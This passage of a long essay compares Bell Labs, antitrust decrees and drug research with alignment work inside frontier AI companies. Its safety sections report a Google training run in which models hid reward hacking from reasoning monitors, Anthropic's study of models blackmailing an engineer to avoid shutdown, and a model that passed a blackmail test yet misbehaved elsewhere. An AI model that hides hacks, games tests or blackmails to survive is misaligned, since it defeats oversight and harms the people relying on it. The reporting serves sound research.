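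The companies that had attended Bell's meetings increased their use of the patents most, relative to their usual patenting, but companies that had not attended accounted for most of the total increase. Both the teaching and the licences therefore seem to have mattered, though the data can't fully separate their effects. Citations rose no further when Bell later had to drop its royalties to zero, which suggests that access to the technology mattered more than its price.

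Nagler and colleagues acknowledge an obvious weakness in the comparison, which is that an invention as important as the transistor has no close match. They got similar results when they compared uses of the same patent in different fields. They also can't say whether licensing led to more inventions or only to earlier ones.

AT&T's openness about Bell Labs' discoveries depended partly on antitrust pressure and partly on how a discovery would affect telephone revenue. Some of its engineers hoped that sharing the transistor would let them learn from what other companies did with it. But the government had sued AT&T in 1949 for monopolising telephone equipment, and observers at the time thought its managers shared the transistor to avoid drawing attention to their market power. AT&T was much less open when an invention threatened its business. Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell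 Labs in 1934, and the company kept it secret because managers feared that customers who worried about being recorded would make fewer calls.

### The 1956 decree

The government's 1949 lawsuit sought to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Department of Defense lobbied hard against this because it considered the Bell System vital to national defence. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept its structure but had to stay out of every industry except telecommunications. It also had to license all its existing patents free of charge. Watzinger and colleagues count 7,820 of these, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. AT&T could charge reasonable royalties on future patents, provided it licensed every applicant on equal terms, and it could require licensees to offer their own relevant patents in return. Gilbert (2019) points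 out that Bell might have licensed its patents without the decree, but other companies could not have relied on that.

In the published version of their study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) measured how much others built on the freed patents. They used the same kind of comparison that Nagler and colleagues later applied to the transistor, but matched the patents on their citations before the lawsuit began in 1949.

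Until 1956, Bell's patents and the comparison patents received nearly the same number of citations. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) reports that other inventors then began to cite Bell's patents more often, and that the gap lasted until about 1961, roughly when the patents expired. It also gives a rough estimate that the extra inventions were worth up to $5.8 billion in total. Nagler and colleagues repeated the comparison without the transistor patents, and their figures imply that citations to the rest rose by about 17 percent. This effect is much smaller than the transistor's, but it applies to thousands of ordinary patents.

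Watzinger and colleagues found that the gains came only from outside telecommunications. They attribute this to AT&T's continued control of the market for telephone equipment. A new company could now copy Bell's telephone designs for free, but it could not reach any customers because the operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones to their lines.

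AT&T sold nothing in other industries, so it could not shut newcomers out of them. More than half of its patents had their main use in those industries, partly because of its military work in the Second World War and partly because of its basic research. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. Large companies had probably found it easier to negotiate licences before the decree.

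The decree did surprisingly little harm to Bell's own research. Bell's inventors built somewhat less on the freed patents, but other companies more than made up for this by building on them more. Watzinger and colleagues think Bell's response was so small because of rate regulation, which meant telephone customers still covered the cost of the research. Bell did shift its work towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter. A company without Bell's protected income might well have cut its research much more, so the decree is weak evidence that governments can force any company to share its findings without reducing its research spending.

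### The 1984 breakup

In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, this time for using its local networks to exclude competitors in equipment and long-distance service. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local operating companies, which became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. They no longer had to favour Western Electric, whose share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

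Many people feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer studied its effect on invention across telecommunications. They counted new patents in 232 narrow technology groups where Bell had received at least five patents in the decade before the lawsuit, and compared them with new patents in 6,144 similar groups where Bell had patented little or nothing. Patenting in both sets of groups had followed similar trends before the breakup.

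From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison would predict, or 1,065 extra patents a year. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7.0 to 31.1 percent, so the breakup probably increased invention, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain. Research spending in the industry also rose, which suggests that companies were inventing more and not just patenting more of what they invented. Most of the increase came from companies that already held patents, many of them in the same technical areas. These companies had evidently been able to invent for the telephone network before the breakup, but had lacked a way to sell to it.

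Bell's own patenting fell after the breakup. To estimate what would have happened without it, Watzinger and Schnitzer combined the patent counts of IBM, Kodak and General Electric in the proportions that best matched Bell's record up to 1981. Compared with this combination, Bell and its successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a drop of 24 percent from Bell's earlier average. But by the same method, with a different mix of companies, their most important patents, those in the top tenth by later citations, increased by about 16 a year from an average of 42.5. An estimate for one company depends heavily on whether others can stand in for it, so the safest conclusion is that the number of important patents did not fall.

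The monopoly had also been slow to use its own inventions. Schnitzer and Watzinger, in a shorter account of their work, note that AT&T took seven decades to sell telephones in any colour but black. Finns could buy mobile phones two years before Americans, although Bell had developed much of the technology. Butler (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, agrees that the monopoly made funding basic research possible. But he concludes from his history of Western Electric that AT&T often held inventions back, staggering their introduction to earn an adequate return on them.

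### What the patent figures miss

Patent counts leave out theorems, measurements and ideas that researchers publish for everyone to use. Shannon's information theory was one of Bell Labs' most valuable contributions, yet it would barely register in a patent count. A decline in open science after 1984 could therefore have left Watzinger and Schnitzer's figures almost unchanged. They point out that researchers won four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards for work at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990. But Bell had probably hired and equipped many of these people under the monopoly, and prizes don't show which projects were never started.

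The National Research Council gives a gloomier account. The local companies stopped paying their fees to Bell Labs in 1984. AT&T kept funding the lab from its remaining revenue, but began to reduce long-term research as competition grew and prices fell. The regional companies set up a joint laboratory, Bellcore, and agreed to fund it for an initial five to seven years. They later sold Bellcore, which had to look for money elsewhere and change its research drastically. At the end of 1995, AT&T decided to split again. Most of Bell Labs went to the equipment maker Lucent, and about a quarter of its research staff joined a new AT&T laboratory.

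The number of researchers at the former Bell companies rose from about 1,200 in 1981 to 1,920 in 1997, then fell to 1,570 by 2001. In the mid-1990s, headcount alone would have suggested that the breakup had not harmed research. The National Research Council was more worried about the shift to short-term projects, and feared that the industry was still relying on discoveries from earlier decades.

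If so, some of the extra patents after 1984 may have come from companies that were now free to use old Bell research. The patent study can't rule this out, because the breakup opened competition in the fields where Bell had done most of its research. The increase would still be a benefit of the breakup, but it wouldn't show that a competitive industry could have produced the earlier research.

### Why other companies gave up their laboratories

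Bell Labs was not the only large laboratory to decline, so the breakup can't be the whole explanation. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) reports that basic and applied research made up about 30 percent of American companies' research and development in 1985, but less than 20 percent in 2015. The rest was development, which turns existing knowledge into products. Companies' total spending on research and development kept growing, but their spending on research barely rose between 1990 and 2010. The number of scientific papers published per company fell by about 20 percent a decade between 1980 and 2006.

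DuPont, Nelson's old example, followed this path. In the 1960s its central laboratory published more papers in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. The company's attitude changed in the 1990s, and it closed the laboratory in 2016. Xerox turned its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) into a separate company in 2002. Researchers at PARC had developed much of what became the personal computer, but other companies made most of the money from it.

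Arora and colleagues argue that research is hard to manage inside a company because it takes years and has few milestones that a non-expert can judge. It survives only if managers protect it from the short-term demands of the rest of the business. But a laboratory with too much protection may lose touch with the business, a danger that managers associated with PARC. Stronger competition, shorter product cycles and more demanding investors made the balance harder to keep. A former research director of IBM told Arora and colleagues that the company had played down a discovery that won its scientists a Nobel Prize, for fear that investors would sell their shares.

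By the 1980s companies could also look elsewhere for ideas. Universities would do the research, startups would turn it into inventions, and large companies would develop and sell the products. Arora and colleagues think this has worked less well than people hoped. University researchers tend to look for insight rather than a solution to a particular problem, so their results need a good deal of further work before they are useful. Startups and university licensing offices rarely have the money or the range of specialists to do that work. A large company laboratory could put chemists, physicists and engineers on one problem for years.

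They have strong evidence that company research declined, but weaker evidence that the decline did damage. They note that American productivity grew 2.82 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, when large laboratories flourished, and 1.62 percent a year from 1970 to 2014. But many other things changed over that century, and the slow period begins fifteen years before the fall they document in research's share. They think the old laboratories are unlikely to return, and would rather improve the present division of labour than try to revive them.

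This can be consistent with the breakup study, because breaking up a monopoly can lead more companies to invent things while leaving fewer of them willing to pay for research with no clear use. For alignment, the second effect would matter most in theory.

### How frontier AI companies compare

Frontier companies have some of what made Bell Labs productive. They have a lot of money, teams from several disciplines, and researchers who work directly with the technology they study. Arora and colleagues expect companies to keep doing research where they have special equipment or private data, especially if they can stop rivals from benefiting. An AI company that does interpretability research on its own models fits this description well. But by the same reasoning, we should expect it to keep the most useful results to itself.

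These companies lack secure monopoly income. Their customers can switch to another model, and long projects have to compete with the next product for staff and computing power. Google comes closest to AT&T's position, since its search business has long earned large profits that don't depend on its AI models. But Google can decide for itself how much of that money goes to research, and AI could threaten its search business.

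Frontier AI companies also lack a regulator who lets them recover research costs through their prices. A government could copy part of that arrangement without creating a monopoly by requiring every frontier company to spend a fixed share of its revenue on alignment research. No company would then fall behind its rivals by paying. For scale, Lucent spent about 1 percent of its revenue on Bell Labs after the split. Deciding what counts would be difficult, because a company could easily relabel product work as alignment research.

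There is no equivalent of the 1956 decree either. Freeing patents would probably achieve little in alignment, where valuable knowledge is more often a training method or an experimental result than a patented invention. Bell's nine-day transistor course is a better precedent because it taught things people could not have learned from the patents. Other frontier companies could use such teaching at once because they have their own models. University researchers would gain less unless they also got access to capable models, just as telephone makers gained little from free patents while AT&T controlled the network.

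## Safety teams inside frontier AI companies

Frontier companies can offer alignment researchers a view of how their models were made, which is hard to get elsewhere. Their staff can read the training data, watch a model's behaviour change during training, and look up which behaviours the company rewarded. Most outsiders can only study the finished model. Google and Anthropic each published a result in 2026 that depended on this access.

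### An accident in Google's training

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Safety researchers value this text because a model's plan to cheat often appears there, such as a plan to make its code pass an automatic test without solving the problem. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking because they earn a high score without doing the task.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words related to hacking became 61 percent less common over the course of training, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common, and the share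 of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning no longer affected the grade. The model in that run mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty was probably the cause. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any product, but Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported much the same effect from a deliberate experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). Google's run showed that the effect can also arise by mistake in ordinary development, so other developers may have caused it without noticing.

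Google's researchers needed the model's reasoning and solutions from the whole run, the details of the penalty, and a second run for comparison to find this out. A university group could repeat the experiment on a model whose weights anyone can download, but it could not have discovered the accident because the records existed only inside Google.

Outsiders can learn some things about a model's reasoning after its release. Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it did not exist yet. Customers were already using the model by the time outsiders could measure this ability.

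Companies also have records of how people use their products. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in an informal research update that it had run automatic checks for unwanted behaviour on responses to 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from users of a free Google service. The team warned that many of the flagged cases were probably false alarms. Still, an outside group would have had no comparable sample to check.

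### How Anthropic traced blackmail to its training data

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved this way and how to prevent it.

Anthropic's researchers considered whether the company had accidentally rewarded behaviour such as blackmail during Claude's safety or capability training. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the blackmail test the model acted on its own using software tools. Where the safety training didn't apply, Claude seemed to fall back on what it had learned from human-written text, including science fiction about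 dangerous AI. An outsider could have guessed this, but checking it required knowledge of the training data.

To reduce misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, Kutasov and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and it fell to about 1 percent with a dataset almost three times as large.

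A very different dataset worked as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In it, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave careful answers in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The quality of the answers mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer against the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably cut its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

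Training on situations like the test also made the test a poor guide to how a model behaved elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model then almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. An outside tester who gave Sonnet 4.5 the published blackmail test would have got a misleadingly reassuring result. Independent testers therefore need to know something about how a company trained its model, even if they play no part in the training.

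Kutasov and colleagues used models from before safety training, Anthropic's training data and exercises, and its preference model, which scores answers during RLHF. Selecting good examples with the preference model worked worse than selecting them with an ordinary language model. They suspect that the preference model, which customers never see, was a poor judge of the dilemmas in those examples at the time. Anthropic could also apply what it learned directly to its next models, which no university can do.

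In these tests, a company evaluated its own models on fictional dilemmas. Anthropic's interpretability team has since been less optimistic about the general approach. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Outside researchers could test the advice method on open models, and their results would be more convincing.

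### What equal footing would cost

Even with all this access, outsiders would have trouble affording the AI tools that now do part of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days.

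The average NSF research grant totals about $576,000 over three years, slightly less than it takes to pay one OpenAI researcher for one year. A professor who spent the whole grant that way would have nothing left for students. The $20 million that NSF and Open Philanthropy offered for research on safe AI systems would have paid for 33 OpenAI researchers for a year.

The comparison exaggerates the gap in some ways. The median covers OpenAI's researchers in general, not its safety staff specifically, and people who don't pay for AI themselves have little reason to economise. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models, so some of the spending probably bought little. A university group might get much of the benefit from cheaper models.

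OpenAI pays what it costs to run its models, presumably well below the list price that a university without a discount pays. Computing power for experiments is an additional expense. Theorists have needed little model access or computing power, but that may change as models get better at mathematics.

A company could close much of this gap at modest cost by letting outside researchers use its models for free, but those researchers would then depend on the company for a resource worth more than their grants.

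### When profit pays for safety

A company will pay for safety research when it expects to earn the money back. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when this happens. In it, one supplier sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The supplier bears no direct cost, but it can charge more for a safer language model.

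The supplier first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency then decides how much extra safety training to do with its own data, and finally the agencies compete for customers. The supplier's training helps every agency, but it is less relevant to any one agency's business than training on that agency's own data.

In a simple version, accidents cost an agency *b*/*N* for each unit it sells, where *N* is the effective amount of safety training. *N* equals *k* + √*n*, where *k* is the agency's own data and *n* is the supplier's. The agency adds data until another unit of data would save less than its price, *p*, which happens at *N* = √(*Ab*/*p*), where *A* measures how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs. If the supplier does more training, the agency does less, but *N* never falls.

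Tsoy found that the agencies do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win customers from its rivals. This is the business stealing that the National Research Council described, and here it increases safety training. With three agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, his formulas imply that *N* is about 29 percent above the industry's most profitable level. But fiercer competition also lowers profits, which in some cases reduces total safety training.

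The supplier, by contrast, may train too little. Suppose more training would cost it 8 and save each of three agencies 4. The total saving of 12 exceeds the cost, so the training is worth doing. But if bargaining gives the supplier half of each agency's saving, it earns only 6 and doesn't do the training. In the simple version of the model, a supplier that gets half the gains collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies still do some training of their own. The agencies then make up the difference, so customers get an equally safe chatbot, but the industry pays more because each agency repeats similar work.

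A regulator could require a minimum level of safety. In the model, such a requirement never lowers investment. If it were too strict, the supplier might leave the market. A subsidy to the supplier would avoid this but would need public money.

The model's most important feature for alignment research is that accidents cost a paying customer money. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. His main measure of welfare doesn't count the harm that accidents do to consumers. He also assumes that the businesses are alike, that AI doesn't let one of them drive out the rest, and that they all buy from one supplier, while real frontier companies compete. The model has not been fitted to any data on what companies spend.

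Within those limits, it is consistent with what happened to RLHF. A business that gives an AI agent access to its email would also pay to keep the agent from blackmailing anyone, so Anthropic's research may well have paid for itself. A safety team that works on failures customers don't notice depends on the company's leaders to protect its budget.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The best-known test of that protection began in July 2023, when OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment*. The team's task was to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led it. OpenAI pledged to give the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement, spread over the four years.

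The team soon published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which Burns and colleagues used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the training of GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising a machine smarter than themselves. GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor, reaching roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The experiment required retraining a version of GPT-4, which outsiders could not do. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers working on the same problem.

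In May 2024, about ten months after the team began, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2024) reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power, and that the team never came close to getting 20 percent. He relied on about half a dozen unnamed sources, but their account fits Leike's.

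OpenAI's pledge was weaker than it sounded because it covered 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, not of everything it would acquire later. If the total had grown tenfold, the pledge would have covered only 2 percent of it. OpenAI published no way to measure whether it was keeping the pledge. Nobody outside the company could enforce it either, whereas Harvard could go to court when NSF cancelled its grants.

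Alignment research at OpenAI continued in other teams. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks and co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*. His move points to a limit on companies' power, since experienced alignment researchers are scarce and a company that treats them badly may lose them to a rival. But their work, including data and unfinished experiments, normally stays with the company.

### The firings of October 2026

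Employers control researchers' jobs as well as their budgets. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

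The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He considered talking to METR part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a message to an outside tester can break a confidentiality rule and still be good for safety. Outsiders can't judge between them without seeing the messages. Companies need confidentiality rules, if only to protect their models from theft. But OpenAI wrote the rules, announced the investigation's findings, and decided the penalty. A safety researcher who isn't sure where the limits are will probably tell outsiders less than the rules allow, which makes independent testing harder.

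### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic has tried to use its ownership structure to protect its leaders from outside pressure. Fortune (2026) described this structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, 50.1 percent of the vote belongs to a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a separate company.

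Public shareholders who wanted Anthropic to spend less on alignment would therefore have almost no way to force it to. This removes one of the pressures that Arora and colleagues blamed for the decline of company laboratories, but not the others. Anthropic lacks the secure income that Bell Labs had, so it still has to match its rivals, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

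These voting rules don't by themselves require the founders to fund alignment research either. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and can do so without losing the vote. Doing so leaves them less to gain from putting profit first, but also less to lose if they run the company badly. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

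So the arrangement protects alignment research only as long as the people in charge want it. Anthropic's public statements are mixed evidence of whether its leaders do. Cheng noticed in November 2026 that the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out some of its most important safety goals, contained no goal for alignment. This is weak evidence, because the roadmap doesn't claim to be complete and Anthropic publishes a good deal of alignment research. But outsiders could have held the company to a public alignment goal.

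### Should safety researchers join these companies?

People who worry about advanced AI disagree sharply about whether to join these teams. Supporters of joining argue that a company can't align its models without employees who know how to do it. Even if a university or nonprofit found an excellent method, somebody inside the company would have to understand it and fit it into the training. Cohen and Levinthal call this ability to use outside knowledge "absorptive capacity". Safety staff may also influence decisions about when to release a model, and can warn the public if something goes badly wrong. If people who worry about safety refuse these jobs, the company may hire somebody who cares less.

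Critics reply that much safety work, like RLHF, helps the company build and sell more powerful models. If safety research speeds up the race between companies, everyone has less time to solve the harder problems. Critics also doubt that a new employee will have much influence. Junior staff may never see the most worrying information, and someone who goes public can usually do so only once. Even the Superalignment team, co-led by a co-founder of OpenAI, struggled to get computing power, by Leike's account.

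Dependence on their employer can affect safety researchers in subtler ways than a refused budget. They are well paid, often partly in shares, and work among people who believe in the company's plans. In 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Even without such terms, pay and friendships can make it hard for researchers to conclude that their employer should stop what it is doing.

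A rough calculation helps explain why the two sides rarely persuade each other. Suppose things go well if either the companies align their own systems or outside researchers solve the problem in time, and that the two outcomes are independent. Someone might give the companies a 20 percent chance and the outsiders 50 percent. If joining a company's safety team raises the companies' chance by 0.01 percentage points, the overall chance rises by only 0.005 points, because half the time the outsiders would have succeeded anyway. If joining also speeds up AI development, a fall of about 0.006 points in the outsiders' chance would cancel the benefit. For someone who gives the companies 50 percent and the outsiders 10 percent, the fall would have to reach 0.018 points.

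Nobody can measure effects this small, so people's answers depend mostly on how much they already trusted the companies and what they think a solution would look like. Those who expect a solution to come from ordinary machine learning, with careful attention to how training shapes a model's behaviour, tend to see the companies as the natural place for the research. Those who think it will need new theory see less reason to join the companies and more reason to fear a faster race.

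The case for joining a company also depends on the kind of research. Probably no one outside Google or Anthropic could have found the misplaced penalty or the gap in Claude's training. The case is much weaker for theorists, and for anyone who can do the same experiments on an open model, because they would accept the employer's control in return for access they mostly don't need.

A researcher who decides to join has the most bargaining power before signing a contract. The disputes at OpenAI suggest asking for a computing budget that both sides can measure and a written list of outside testers the researcher may speak to freely. An employer could still break these promises, but it would be harder to dispute later what they were.

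## Drug research: universities, startups and large companies

A safety team at a frontier company can take an idea from a first experiment to a finished product. In drug research, three kinds of institution usually divide that work. University scientists, paid largely by governments, find out how a disease or a part of the body works. Startups turn some of their findings into candidate drugs. Large companies run trials on thousands of patients, then make and sell the drugs that pass.

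Economists have studied this arrangement more closely than almost any other in science. It has worked well in many respects, but companies tend to avoid treatments that take a long time to test, and both companies and universities have left many trial results unpublished.

### The mRNA vaccine

The COVID-19 vaccines made by Pfizer and Moderna depended on universities, startups and large companies. Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions from a cell's genes to the parts of the cell that make proteins. The vaccines use mRNA to deliver instructions for one of the virus's proteins, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. For years the idea looked impractical because laboratory-made mRNA caused inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania reported that they could largely prevent this by altering some of the molecule's chemical building blocks.

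Arora and colleagues credit startups, including BioNTech, Moderna and Arbutus, with key elements of the technology for getting fragile mRNA into cells safely. Pfizer, a large established company, then tested, produced and distributed BioNTech's vaccine. The main trial enrolled about 44,000 people, far more than a university or a young company could easily have managed in a few months.

Federal grants had supported the science behind the COVID-19 vaccines for years. Pfizer and BioNTech developed their vaccine internally, while Moderna received substantial government research funding. The government also agreed to buy doses before the trials had finished, and Arora and colleagues consider such contracts vital to the last stages of development.

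Karikó received limited support from the University of Pennsylvania. She struggled to win grants, the university demoted her in 1995, and she joined BioNTech in 2013, ten years before she and Weissman won a Nobel Prize. The vaccine is also an example chosen because it succeeded, so it can't show how often universities, startups and large companies work together this well.

*Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Cockburn and Henderson, 2001) provides broader evidence. It traces the histories of the 21 drugs introduced between 1965 and 1992 that two industry experts picked as the most important for medical practice. Companies developed only five of these with essentially no help from publicly funded research. For the 17 drugs whose enabling discovery has a clear date, the time from that discovery to the first sale ranged from 7 to 67 years, with a median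 of 19. Few companies would pay for research that takes so long to produce a drug they can sell.

Ideas also moved in the other direction. Doctors treating patients, rather than basic researchers, first recognised that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. An effective drug against high cholesterol appeared at the same time as the Nobel-winning research on how the body handles cholesterol, not years afterwards.

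### Why a drug is easy to own

A drug is much easier to protect than the heat-resistant metal in Arrow's example. Its patent can specify the exact molecule. A rival who sells that molecule is easy to catch, because anyone can analyse a pill and selling it requires a regulator's permission. A rival who changes the molecule enough to avoid the patent usually has to run new trials.

Without the patent, copying would be cheap. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, note that makers of generic drugs are usually ready to enter the market as soon as a patent expires. Patents also help startups, which can sell or license a promising molecule long before it becomes a product. (Startups that sell alignment research seldom have anything so easy to own.)

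Even so, earlier studies cited by Budish and colleagues found that drug companies generally capture only 2 to 20 percent of the social value of their innovations. The share is zero for some medical knowledge. No company would pay for an expensive trial of whether a certain exercise pattern prevents heart disease, because it could not charge people for exercising. Finding a new use for an old drug can be similarly unprofitable once generic versions are on sale. Tamoxifen was already an established cancer drug when a publicly funded trial showed that it could also prevent breast cancer in women at high risk.

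### Cancer treatments that take too long to test

Patents also favour drugs that companies can test quickly. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before starting human trials, because a rival might otherwise file first. Each year of testing therefore leaves one less year of sales under patent.

Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One took 3 years and tested a treatment for cancer that had already spread. The other tested a treatment for cancer still confined to the prostate, and took 18 years because most of its patients lived much longer. A company paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a government body, paid for the long one.

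Their model shows how much this difference in length can matter. Suppose a patent lasts *T* years and testing takes *t* of them. Let each year of a drug's use count for δ times as much as the year before, since later benefits are worth less and a better drug may come along. For a company that is no more impatient than society, the share of the drug's useful life that the patent covers is then

1 − δ^(*T* − *t*).

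If *T* is 20 and δ is 0.95, the patent covers 58 percent of the useful life of a drug that takes 3 years to test, but only 10 percent if testing takes 18 years. American law can extend a patent by up to five years to make up for time spent in trials, which would raise the 10 percent to about 30 percent.

A delay reduces a company's incentive to develop a drug more than it reduces the drug's value to society, because patients keep benefiting after the patent expires, while the company's profits mostly disappear. If managers care too little about distant profits, they will avoid long projects even more.

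Budish and colleagues tested this by matching a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with data on how long patients survived. A cancer trial usually has to show that a treatment prolongs life, so trials take longer when patients survive longer. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread widely, about 10 percent of whom lived for five years. Just over 6,000 were open to patients whose cancer had not spread, about 70 percent of whom lived that long. Only about 500 trials tested ways to prevent cancer.

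This pattern could have other explanations, such as a lack of good ideas for treating early cancer. Blood cancers provide a check, because regulators accept changes in blood cell counts as evidence that a drug works. Researchers call this a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about and is available sooner. Among blood cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials.

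The length of testing is a much more convincing explanation for the larger number of blood cancer trials than blood cancers being easier to study. If they were easier to study, they should have had more trials at every level of survival. But when patients had little time to live, so that a surrogate saved little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials.

A wise government would also prefer shorter trials, so the blood cancer comparison doesn't prove that companies choose badly. Budish and colleagues therefore compared private trials with public ones. When five-year survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer privately funded ones. Public funders paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. All six drugs that US regulators had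 approved to prevent cancer had relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

To estimate the harm from the delays, Budish and colleagues asked how survival would have changed if progress against other cancers had matched progress against blood cancers between 1973 and 2003. They estimated an average loss of about 1.07 years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, that totals about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion.

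That is an estimate of what faster testing would have been worth, and only part of it reflects companies' poor incentives. Budish and colleagues can't tell how much of the distortion comes from patents and how much from impatient managers. The difference is important for alignment because patent terms probably have little effect on what AI companies study, while impatience could have a large effect when a new model comes out every few months.

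### How public research leads to company patents

Government funding for early, slow research could give companies results to build on, or it could replace research they would have done anyway. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied this using grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. In 2008 NIH paid for 28 percent of American medical research, drug companies for 37 percent and biotechnology companies for 15 percent.

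NIH may give more money to fields that are already promising, so simply comparing company patents in fields with more and less funding would be misleading. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by using the way NIH chooses grants. Committees of scientists score the applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order of rank until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so a research area with more of its applications just above it has mostly been lucky. Azoulay and colleagues measured what happened to company patents in areas that got this extra money.

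"Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting" found that another $10 million of NIH money led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one patent for every two or three grants. The count included all patents related to a research area, even those that did not cite NIH-funded papers. If public money had merely replaced company research, this total would not have risen.

Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. Nelson had expected this of basic research in 1959, and it gives some support to funding alignment research broadly instead of choosing only projects with an obvious use. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), a related study by three of the same researchers, found that basic and applied grants led to patents about equally often.

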